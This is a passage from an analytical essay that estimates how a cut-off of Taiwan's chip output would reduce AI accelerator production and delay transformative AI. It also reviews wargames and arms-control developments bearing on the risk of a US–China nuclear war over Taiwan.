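| 20 months | Other companies catch up with TSMC | A report that a forum post cites |
| 3 years | No new iPhones after one missile hits Hsinchu | A Taiwanese science-park researcher |
| About 15 years | World chip output stays at the level of the early 2000s | Jordan Schneider, 2022 |
| Decades | One country makes leading-edge chips entirely alone | Chris Miller |

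The 20-month figure has spread through *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post arguing that forecasters should allow for a conflict over Taiwan unrelated to AI. The post links to a report for the estimate but gives neither its title nor its reasoning, so it is hard to know what "catch up" means. Twenty months is believable as an estimate of how long Samsung or Intel would need to make a comparable chip with tolerable yields, and may even be a little long now that both have 2-nanometre-class processes. It can't be right for replacing the lost volume, because Wei's figure of two to three years for a single fab is already longer.

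The same post quotes a far gloomier prediction from Schneider, who writes and broadcasts about Chinese technology, that output would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". This looks much too pessimistic if only Taiwan is lost. In 2022 Taiwan made about 40 per cent of the world's logic chips at 10 to 22 nanometres and 30 per cent of those on older processes, according to Tom's Hardware. Most production of both kinds would therefore continue elsewhere, and nearly all of it is well beyond what anyone could make in 2003. Fifteen years is a more plausible estimate of how long the industry might need to return to the path it would otherwise have followed.

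Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* gives a three-year estimate for the area around Hsinchu, where TSMC has six major fabs. Three years is about right for rebuilding a fab, but one missile would be very unlikely to destroy all six, and TSMC also has fabs elsewhere in Taiwan. Miller's answer, in Taiwan News, is about complete national self-sufficiency, which isn't necessary to resume making accelerators because the United States could keep buying Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

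Three assumptions account for most of the remaining distance between the short and long estimates.

Recovery time depends partly on whether TSMC's engineers get out of Taiwan. Schneider's estimate of 15 years makes most sense if nearly all of the company's knowledge stays on the island, which was a more natural assumption in 2022 than it is today. TSMC now employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, who have matched Taiwan's yields on a 4-nanometre process. However, they could ask headquarters for help, and they haven't yet started up a 3-nanometre line. If a few hundred experienced engineers joined them, new fabs might reach good yields within a year of installation. Without that help, two or three years would be more realistic.

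Samsung and Intel buy some important supplies from Taiwan, but losing them would probably reduce output at the surviving fabs for months rather than a decade. Gudeng, a Taiwanese company, makes many of the sealed pods that protect the masks in extreme-ultraviolet machines, and Taiwanese firms make silicon wafers and the circuit boards on which packaged chips sit. Most of these items have another supplier. The American company Entegris also makes the pods, and Japanese companies dominate silicon wafers. The industry is more worried about circuit boards for very large packages, because they were already scarce.

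**Whether South Korea and Japan are at war** makes the biggest difference. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan* puts the losses for industries that use leading-edge chips at 85 per cent in a war that also severely cuts South Korean production. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* reports one analyst's view that an invasion would put South Korean chipmakers out of action, while American manufacturers would lose little and Intel would gain customers.

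For accelerators, losing South Korea would be even worse than those figures imply, because most high-bandwidth memory comes from there. Micron, the American supplier, makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. Without high-bandwidth memory, nobody could turn the dies made in Phoenix into working accelerators. Japan's photoresist would be almost as hard to replace. In the CSIS invasion games, American forces fought from Japanese bases and Japan lost aircraft, so Japan would probably be drawn into the war if China invaded. Missiles aimed at air bases might not hit chemical plants, but Japan's exports would still have to leave by sea or air.

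### How much accelerator output would survive

The ranges below compare the annual rate of production after a cut-off with the rate just before it. They leave out accelerators made in China for Chinese buyers.

| Time after the cut-off | South Korea and Japan keep producing | Both largely stop exporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5–20% | 0–5% |
| 3 years | 25–50% | 5–20% |
| 5 years | 60–100% | 20–60% |

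The milder column assumes that:

- the cut-off comes in early 2027 and is complete, so that nothing leaves Taiwan's fabs or packaging lines for five years
- accelerators get priority over phones and laptops, through higher prices or government orders
- the surviving fabs can still get machines, parts and chemicals from Europe, Japan and the United States
- some of TSMC's engineers are already abroad or manage to leave
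- nobody attacks the fabs in Arizona or elsewhere outside Taiwan

Packaging would limit production in the early years. TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity, and other Taiwanese companies have some of the rest, so perhaps 5 to 10 per cent would survive at first. Emergency measures might double that within a year. If the surviving lines then expanded two and a half times over the next two years, they would reach 25 to 50 per cent of pre-conflict capacity by the third year. This assumes about half the increase TSMC achieved between 2023 and 2025, because its rivals would have few of its engineers and suppliers. By the fifth year, wafers and lithography machines would be the limit. The range for that year is wide because nobody knows how well Samsung, Intel or TSMC's Phoenix site, cut off from headquarters, would run 3-nanometre lines at scale.

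In the harsher column, memory is the limiting factor at every date. This column assumes that new memory plants in the United States take about as long as new fabs, and that fighting or a blockade keeps most South Korean and Japanese supplies off the market for at least two years.

These figures support the third premise if the loss of Taiwan's production is permanent or lasts for years. They don't apply to a five-month blockade that leaves the fabs intact, or to a brief embargo on captured fabs.

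If the conflict began in 2030, the share surviving the first year might be 20 to 40 per cent, because Arizona should by then have its own packaging plants and be making 3-nanometre wafers. The estimate assumes that memory would still arrive from South Korea.

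## How many years AI would lose

A cut-off would stop new AI chips from arriving, but the chips already in data centres would keep running, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of them. Losing Taiwan's output for three years would therefore set AI back by less than three years. On current figures, the field would be about 1.3 years behind when the three years ended. The gap would eventually grow to a little over two years because the chip industry would resume growing from a lower base. The argument's fourth premise, that transformative AI would arrive years later, therefore holds only if transformative AI is still at least three years away when the conflict begins.

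### A stock of chips and a yearly flow

The compute stock is the total capacity of the AI chips in use, and the compute flow is the new capacity that arrives each year. The usual unit for both is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

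The industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only about 16 million of these were running, because data centres take months to install new chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests a total of roughly 50 million at the end of 2026.

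If *K* is the stock, *F* is the yearly flow and *d* is the share of the stock that owners retire each year, then the stock changes at the rate

dK/dt = F − d × K

The example below sets the stock at the start of the conflict to 1 and makes four assumptions:

- Without a conflict, the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found this rate for the flow since 2024, and a stock eventually grows as fast as the flow that feeds it.
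- Owners retire 20 per cent of the stock each year, which means that a chip lasts five years on average. Epoch AI thinks a typical lifespan is three to six years.
- The flow falls to 20 per cent of its pre-war level for three years. This is roughly the average of the earlier estimates of surviving production if South Korea and Japan keep exporting.
- Algorithms improve threefold a year, so that the same chips do the work of three times as many. Effective compute is computing capacity multiplied by these gains.

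Before the conflict, the flow of new chips must be 1.12 times the stock per year, with 0.92 producing the growth and 0.20 replacing old chips. The 0.92 is the natural logarithm of 2.5, the yearly growth factor, because chips arrive continuously. Cutting the flow to 20 per cent of that level leaves 0.22, barely enough to replace old chips. After three years the stock is only 1.05 times its starting level. Without the conflict it would have passed 1.05 in about three weeks and reached 15.6 after three years, so hardware is 2.9 years behind.

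Better algorithms make up for more than half of that loss. They improve 27-fold in three years, which brings effective compute to 28 times its starting level. Without the conflict, effective compute would have grown 7.5-fold a year (2.5-fold from computing power times 3-fold from algorithms) and reached that level after about 1.7 years, so the field is 1.3 years behind. If one AI company also gained the use of its rivals' existing chips and this multiplied its computing power by 2.5, it would be only 0.9 years behind.

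At these growth rates, each year that hardware falls behind sets effective compute back by about five and a half months. A five-month blockade that left the fabs intact would eliminate about half a year of chip output and so delay AI by about three months.

| Change to the example | Years behind after three years |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.3 |
| Chips last ten years on average | 1.2 |
| Chips last three years on average | 1.4 |
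| Stock was growing 3.3-fold a year before the conflict | 1.5 |
| No new chips at all | 1.7 |
| Algorithms improve only twofold a year during the cut-off | 1.9 |
| Algorithms improve ninefold a year, with or without a conflict | 0.9 |
| One company gets 2.5 times as many chips | 0.9 |

The lifespan of chips makes little difference to the estimate, and what happens to algorithms matters much more. Epoch AI points out that the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock, so few chips would be near the end of their lives when a conflict began. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* is the source of the 3.3-fold growth rate, and it covers the years since 2022, including the surge of 2023.

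### Why the delay keeps growing after production resumes

After three years the surviving factories are expanding again, but they still add far less capacity than the industry would have added without a conflict. Suppose production rises to 40 per cent of its pre-war level in the fourth year and 70 per cent in the fifth, returns to the full pre-war level at the end of the fifth, and then grows 2.5-fold a year as before. Production then reaches every later level five years late, and the delay in effective compute levels off at about 2.3 years.

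The delay to any particular milestone depends on how close it was when the conflict began:

| Time to the milestone when the conflict begins | Delay | Delay if one company gets 2.5 times as many chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 years | None |
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 3 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 5 years | 2.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |

A conflict would delay transformative AI by two years only if it began at least three years before transformative AI would otherwise have arrived. The table slightly overstates the delay to a very near milestone, because chips that had already left Taiwan would keep coming online for a few months.

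Five years is an optimistic estimate of how long production would take to return to its old level. If it took eight years, as it might if South Korea and Japan were also at war, a distant milestone would be delayed by about 3.6 years.

However, the example assumes that compute would otherwise have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, which looks difficult. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output, and doubts that the leading companies can keep up their pace unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. If growth would have slowed to 1.5-fold a year anyway, AI would lose only about 1.3 years from a five-year setback in hardware.

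### Whether algorithms would keep improving

Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments on chips, but the calculation treats algorithmic progress as independent of the chip supply. If the stock of chips stayed flat, researchers could run about as many experiments each year as before the conflict, not 2.5 times as many. Progress would slow if each new improvement takes more experiments to find than the last.

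The number of years lost depends partly on why AI progress has recently sped up, which is disputed. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If he is right, a cut-off would lose more years than the main example suggests, and the 1.9 years in the first table would be closer to the truth.

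If METR is right, AI could make up for some of the missing chips by speeding up research. The forecasting group AI Futures Project calculates from METR's figures that AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (Lifland, Halstead et al., *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). But automated researchers need chips too, and a company whose stock of chips has stopped growing has to divide it among running those researchers, running their experiments and serving customers.

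Existing chips could still run a great many AI agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion could soon exist, though this is an upper bound and assumes cheap models. Scarcity would also push companies to use their chips more efficiently. Algorithmic progress therefore seems more likely to slow modestly than to collapse. A modest slowdown would put the field 1.3 to 1.9 years behind after three years.

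### Money and memory

A war would probably cause a deep recession, and investors might stop funding AI. Lower spending would do limited harm to the compute stock, at least at first. If only a fifth of the usual chips were for sale, AI companies could halve their budgets and still buy all of them, unless prices more than doubled. The greater danger is that companies would stop paying for the new fabs and packaging plants that recovery depends on. To invest in a new fab, a company has to believe that customers will still want the chips in 2032 and that Taiwan won't have resumed production by then.

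A shortage of high-bandwidth memory would reduce the flow of chips further. If South Korea stopped exporting this memory and the flow averaged 5 per cent of its pre-war level, AI would be about 1.6 years behind after three years, a third of a year more than without the shortage. The slower recovery afterwards would matter more than this extra delay.

Memory is especially important for running AI agents, which work through long documents and code. The total memory bandwidth of new AI chips, the speed at which they can move data in and out of memory, grows 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. That helps explain why Li found that the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute rose 2.6-fold. If new chips stopped arriving, this faster growth would stop too. If the example used 4.6-fold growth, the field would be 1.6 years behind instead of 1.3.

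### Pooling the chips that already exist

The estimates of surviving production already assume that AI gets priority over phones and laptops. A government could go further and decide which AI work comes first. Much of the world's AI compute is used for something other than building and running the most advanced models, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

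Those figures make a 2.5-fold increase plausible. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Adding the chips that Anthropic and xAI used would have roughly doubled that, and adding those of Google's and Meta's AI labs would have multiplied it by about 3.5. The US government would need to deal with only a few owners. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

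To pool their chips, companies would have to give up paying customers when supply was already short. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output, measured in tokens (pieces of text), is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it grows 3.4-fold. The pooled chips would not work as one machine, because they are of several designs and sit in data centres hundreds of miles apart. Rival companies would also lose the compute for their own research, some of which would have led to useful discoveries.

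The leading companies were also on course to take a larger share of computing power without any war. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. A company that would have kept up that pace loses 1.7 years to the cut-off without pooling and 1.3 years with it. Pooling also works only once, so it would help most with milestones that were already close.

### Earlier attempts at an estimate

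In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated a 30 per cent chance that a war would derail transformative AI before 2043, with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as their main example. They expected the loss of TSMC to delay AI by "a handful of years". Nvidia would have to move its designs to Samsung, which would need more fabs to supply both Nvidia and TSMC's other customers. Investors would hesitate to fund those fabs because nobody would know whether the conflict was about to escalate or end.

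One critic thought Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave too much weight to a single company, TSMC. Samsung was perhaps one generation behind TSMC and Intel two, and Nvidia had recently used Samsung for some of its best chips. The critic also couldn't tell how much of the 30 per cent came from the loss of TSMC and how much from the risk of a global war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they thought AI was feasible without TSMC but would take longer. They doubted that Nvidia could outbid Apple, which was earning about $10 billion a month in profit. They added that by 2035 the AI industry might be so large that it already filled Samsung's fabs as well, leaving it no alternative supplier.

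Circumstances have since changed on both points in that reply. With almost $1 trillion a year to spend, AI companies could now probably outbid Apple for wafers. But they already use nearly all of the world's advanced packaging capacity, so they couldn't get more of it elsewhere.

The 30 per cent figure also depends heavily on the 2043 deadline. A delay of a few years prevents transformative AI by 2043 only if it would otherwise have arrived shortly before then. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted this, and thought a delay might have an even chance of pushing AI past 2043 if AI was otherwise likely to arrive in the five or ten years before then. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2030 would need to adjust their figure before using it.

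#### An invasion within AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a race between a leading American company, "OpenBrain", and a Chinese one, "DeepCent". A forum post from later that year, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, adds an invasion to it. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) The post simulates the destruction of Taiwan's industry in March or November 2026:

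- The rate at which American companies receive new chips falls 12- to 18-fold.
- The American government gives OpenBrain its rivals' chips, which multiplies its compute by 2.5. China does the same for DeepCent in May 2026.
- China steals Agent-2, one of OpenBrain's models, in January 2027.
- Research speed is proportional to compute in one version and to its square root in the other.

If research speed is proportional to compute, an invasion in November 2026 eliminates the American lead by October 2028, when both companies have done about 3 × 10²⁹ operations of work. An invasion in March 2026 eliminates it by June 2028. If research speed is instead proportional to the square root of compute, OpenBrain keeps a lead of three months after the March invasion and eight months after the November one.

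The post is mostly about who wins the race, but its equations can also be used to estimate how much time AI would lose. Without an invasion, OpenBrain would take 29 months to complete 10²⁹ operations. With a November invasion and no pooling, it would take about 33 months by the post's count. With pooling, it would take 25 months, so OpenBrain would finish four months sooner than without an invasion. This result is a little artificial, because the government could pool the chips without a war, but it agrees with the main example here, where pooling eliminates the delay to a milestone one year away.

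The scenario's growth assumptions have held up well. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the global stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and the actual stock is slightly ahead of that. The post quotes the scenario's view that about half of past progress came from better algorithms, which is close to the 55 per cent implied by the example here. Its least believable assumption is that DeepCent's compute would keep growing fivefold a year after Taiwan's chip supply was lost.

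#### A war that has nothing to do with AI

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters rarely consider a conflict over Taiwan, and that those who do usually imagine China attacking because of AI. At the time, some of the forecasters behind AI 2027 had moved their median dates for superintelligence into the 2030s, which left several years in which a war could start for reasons unrelated to AI. The post says that readers who are fairly confident of superintelligence before 2030 should give its argument less weight. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier again, which weakens the argument for anyone who trusts those forecasts.

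### Whether the United States or China would have more compute

The United States would very probably keep more computing power than China for at least the first few years. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that China's share includes the chips it makes itself, and that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the estimated capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

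China would lose less of its domestic production, because its fabs don't depend on TSMC. If the American stock stayed flat, China would draw level in just under three years if its own stock doubled every year, or in almost five if it grew by half each year. Even the slower pace might be difficult, because much of China's compute has come from abroad, including an estimated $3 billion of chips smuggled in through Malaysia, according to Stewart. The United States would presumably stop legal sales and try harder to stop smuggling once the two countries were fighting.

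Stewart also reports research by Epoch AI that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain. But American chipmakers also depend on China. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, says that China accounts for just over 5 per cent of their equipment and materials but has some 90 per cent of the rare earths they need. A Chinese embargo on rare earths would slow the replacement fabs in Arizona and Texas, but it wouldn't affect the chips already in American data centres.

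How the conflict ended could change the balance between the US and China. According to the forum post on war timelines, a settlement might give China access to TSMC's production or ASML's machines, especially if American leaders didn't yet think AI was very important. In another scenario from the post, both sides attack fabs, which could leave nobody making advanced chips. The larger American stock of chips would then be a lasting advantage, provided the data centres survived.

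A lead in chips doesn't guarantee a lead in AI. China's best models are only months behind despite having far less compute, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A cut-off would make theft more valuable, since a stolen method would save computing power that China couldn't buy.

### Would the conflict come too late to matter?

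The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts leave almost no time for a conflict over Taiwan to start before AI surpasses human researchers. Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

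Their main reason is METR's report. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Several simple extrapolations now give a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. These extrapolations are not entirely independent, since some rely on Anthropic's own reports of how much AI helps its staff.

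A few months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found a very different view among experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate prediction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports their forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

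| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Whom AI has to beat | The top human experts | Professionals at the 90th percentile |
| At what | Virtually all tasks | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown | It happens this century |
| When the forecasters answered | November 2026 | April and May 2026 |
| Forecast | 35–65% before 2028 | Median of 2047 or 2050 |

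The definitions explain only a little of the 20-year gap. "Every" occupation is a harder standard to meet than "virtually all" tasks, because one occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date for years. But the AI Futures Project requires AI to outperform more capable people, which should make its date later. The panel answered before METR's report, and some of its members would probably give earlier dates today. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain.

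Most of the gap comes from a real disagreement about whether automating AI research would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. Tadepalli accepts much of METR's evidence but thinks it is irrelevant to this step. AI may quickly learn to write code and run experiments because a computer can check the results, but still need years to gather data about work where success is harder to measure. In that case, METR's report would be a reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher soon, but a much weaker reason to expect transformative AI soon.

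With a 5 per cent yearly chance of conflict, the odds that one comes first, or early enough to cause a two-year delay, are:

| When transformative AI would otherwise arrive | Conflict comes first | Conflict comes at least three years before |
|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 10% | 0% |
| In 5 years | 23% | 10% |
| In 10 years | 40% | 30% |
| In 21 years (2047) | 66% | 60% |

If transformative AI is due in 2028, it is already too late for a conflict to delay it by two years. Someone who gives a 50 per cent chance that it is two years away, 25 per cent that it is ten and 25 per cent that it is 21 would get about a 23 per cent chance of a conflict early enough to cause that delay. That falls to about 11 per cent if only half of such conflicts stop production for as long as the example assumes. The chance would be lower still for conflicts in the 2030s, when more leading-edge fabs and packaging plants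 should be running outside Taiwan.

A conflict could still matter after AI passed the capability milestones in these forecasts, because even very capable AI would need many chips to transform the economy. At current growth, the world will have about 125 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and more than 300 million a year later. A cut-off in 2029 would therefore slow the spread of AI through the economy, but the world would already have far more chips than it does today. AI that outperformed the best engineers could also help design and run the replacement fabs, although concrete would still take time to set and ASML would still have to deliver its machines.

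## Nuclear war over Taiwan and the case for reducing nuclear risk

The argument's fifth premise is that some causes are worth more in a world where AI is delayed than they seem now. Reducing the risk of nuclear war is an obvious candidate, because a conflict over Taiwan that cut off the chip supply could set two nuclear powers against each other. Most of the extra value comes from the danger that this conflict turns nuclear. The delay to AI adds much less, since it only lengthens the time in which some other nuclear war could happen.

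### How the fighting could turn nuclear

American forces defending Taiwan would want to hit ports, airfields and missile launchers on the Chinese mainland, because an invasion depends on them. China's stated policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but *Confronting Armageddon* (Mark Cancian, 2024) reports that some Chinese analysts have suggested China might use them first if American missiles hit the mainland or if Chinese troops were losing on Taiwan.

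An American strike on China's conventional forces could also destroy nuclear ones. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, and some Chinese command centres serve both kinds of force. Suppose the United States bombs one of these centres to stop missile attacks on its bases in Japan. Chinese leaders lose contact with some of their nuclear units and can't tell whether this is a side effect or the start of an attempt to disarm them. If they believe they are being disarmed, they have a reason to fire before they lose the rest. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon, China has begun building the ability to launch on warning, meaning before incoming missiles land. Launching on warning would leave Chinese leaders even less time to find out whether they were being disarmed.

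A leader who expects to lose power after an ordinary defeat has little to lose from a desperate move, and political scientists call making such a move gambling for resurrection. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders would have more reason to gamble than American ones, because pictures of tens of thousands of captured Chinese soldiers might threaten Communist Party rule, while the American system of government would survive the loss of Taiwan.

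China also has reasons to doubt that the United States would hold back. Washington has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and some American strategists have proposed using them against an invasion fleet as it unloads off Taiwan's beaches. Chinese worries about this idea were visible by late 2018. The mistrust could be made worse by how China stores its weapons, since it is thought to keep most warheads away from their missiles. Cancian estimates that getting a larger arsenal ready to fire would take about a month and would be impossible to hide. Beijing might do this as a precaution, but Washington would see hundreds of warheads moving towards missiles and might prepare for an attack.

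China could make nuclear threats early in a war over Taiwan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report* describes two exercises by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Both China teams threatened nuclear use early, hoping to keep the United States out, though neither side thought it needed to carry out such a threat early on. CNAS's later study *Over the Brink* (2024) concluded that limited nuclear use would become more attractive to China in a long war, though it would not necessarily lead to a general nuclear war.

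A longer war also allows more time for it to turn nuclear by accident. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models this risk in a conventional war. Stronger conventional forces affect both who is likely to win and how long the fighting lasts, so Schram finds that deterrence may require more of them than it would if nuclear accidents were impossible. If every week of fighting carries the same small risk, a 20-week war is about five times as likely to turn nuclear by accident as a four-week one. Cancian thinks nuclear use is less likely in a blockade than in an invasion. That is probably true in any given week, but a blockade could last much longer.

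### Fifteen runs of a nuclear wargame

*Confronting Armageddon* reports the most thorough public test of these ideas. CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) added nuclear weapons to the earlier CSIS invasion game and ran it 15 times, with 85 participants and a Chinese landing set in 2028. The players formed American, Chinese and Japanese teams, and the Americans also commanded Taiwan's forces.

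The players acted as regional military commanders, so they could recommend a nuclear attack but not order one. The organisers played the national leaders. They approved every request, without telling the players they would, to see as many nuclear cases as possible. After each turn, a team could offer a ceasefire on one of four terms: a Chinese surrender on the island, a phased Chinese withdrawal, a Chinese-held enclave on Taiwan, or an American withdrawal.

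Between runs, the organisers varied which targets on the Chinese mainland American forces could strike (none, only those that were clearly not nuclear, or any) and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

As in the earlier invasion games, the landing usually failed once China had lost too many ships to supply it, here between the third and fifth weeks. The China team faced defeat in 12 of the 15 games and used nuclear weapons in seven of those, typically between 12 and 30. In the eighth case of nuclear use, an American team used the weapons. The United States and Japan usually lost about 270 aircraft and 20 ships in the first week, and this team wrongly concluded that it was losing the war.

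| Who attacked first with nuclear weapons | What the other side did | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, facing defeat | Gave up the fight | 2 | China kept an enclave on Taiwan |
| China, facing defeat | Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept an enclave on Taiwan |
| China, facing defeat | Attacked cities, or military targets inside them | 3 | General nuclear war, with hundreds of millions of casualties |
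| China, facing defeat | Attacked Chinese troops on Taiwan | 1 | Return to the pre-war position |
| United States, fearing defeat | Retaliated against the United States | 1 | Several million American casualties; China kept an enclave |
| Neither side | – | 7 | Five Chinese withdrawals, one enclave, one unfinished |

The table leaves out the opening moves of two games, where China set off a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere. The electromagnetic pulse from such an explosion disables electronics without killing anyone directly. One American team responded with the same kind of attack and the other did nothing. Conventional fighting continued in both games.

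Like the blockade results, the count of eight games out of 15 is not a forecast, and Cancian points out that the organisers had removed the politicians who might say no. Nuclear powers have fought many conventional wars since 1945 without using their nuclear weapons. The China specialists who took part disagreed about whether Beijing would take this gamble, and several thought it would find a nuclear attack on Taiwan abhorrent because it regards the Taiwanese as compatriots. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Is China Prepared to Uncork the Nuclear Option?* (2024) reports on an Atlantic Council study that predicts China would drop its no-first-use policy if an invasion began to fail.

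Attacks on the mainland never led a China team to seriously consider using nuclear weapons. American forces sank missile submarines in two games, accidentally destroyed nuclear warheads in another and hit shared command centres in two. Each time, the China team decided that enough of its arsenal had survived. This is only partly reassuring, because the players could count their remaining missiles on a board and had time to discuss what had happened. Real leaders with broken communications might have only minutes to decide. Only about a quarter of the China players were experts on the country. The games therefore provide better evidence that defeat is dangerous than that strikes on command centres are safe.

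The designers also concluded that a larger American arsenal would not have helped. *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian 2025) says that the China teams knew they were outgunned and took the risk anyway, whether they faced 300 American warheads or 1,000. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters 2026) draws a more hawkish lesson from an exercise at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That exercise introduced nuclear escalation three weeks into a war in 2030 and gave China the advantage in shorter-range nuclear weapons, which left the American side with fewer options. But in the 15 CSIS and MIT games, no American team felt that it lacked a suitable weapon. Those games deserve more weight because the designers repeated them under fixed rules and let the players decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

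### China's arsenal and the end of New START

China had about 290 nuclear warheads in 2019. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the number at 620 in June 2026 (Choi, 2026, *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). A month later, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated about 600. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030, and *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035. China has also built some 320 silos for long-range missiles since 2020. In July, it tested a submarine-launched missile in the Pacific that flew more than 7,200 kilometres.

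Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, thinks that China's nuclear strategy has stayed the same but its main adversary has changed. China built its old force to retaliate against Soviet cities, and now wants one that could survive an American first strike and get past American missile defences. Officials in Washington often describe the build-up instead as a race to match the United States. In November 2025 Beijing repeated that it would not use nuclear weapons first. If Zhang is right, the build-up has mixed effects on the danger over Taiwan. Leaders who are confident that their missiles would survive have less reason to fire them early, but launch on warning makes a false alarm more dangerous, and more warheads could kill more people.

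New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving no enforceable limits on any nuclear arsenal for the first time since the 1970s. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep respecting the treaty's main limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

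The treaty never covered China, so its end has only an indirect effect on a war over Taiwan. The United States can now load more warheads onto its existing missiles, and if it does, Chinese planners will have another reason to fear a first strike and to build more warheads of their own.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable. The three countries already belong to a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France that has produced nothing tangible since 2010. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported a more hopeful sign, that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before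 it joins any talks.

China and the United States are more likely to fight a nuclear war over Taiwan than over any other dispute. They last held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue them because it objected to American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Two reasons why nuclear work gains value

A war over Taiwan would directly raise the chance of nuclear use. Anyone who thinks such a war is likely therefore has a reason to work on reducing nuclear risk, whatever they believe about AI.

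A later arrival of transformative AI supplies a separate reason, because it would mean more years of exposure to nuclear war of any kind. The sum works in the same way as the earlier one for the odds of a conflict. At a constant 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war is:

- over 5 years, 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5 per cent
- over 15 years, 1 − 0.995¹⁵, or about 7.2 per cent

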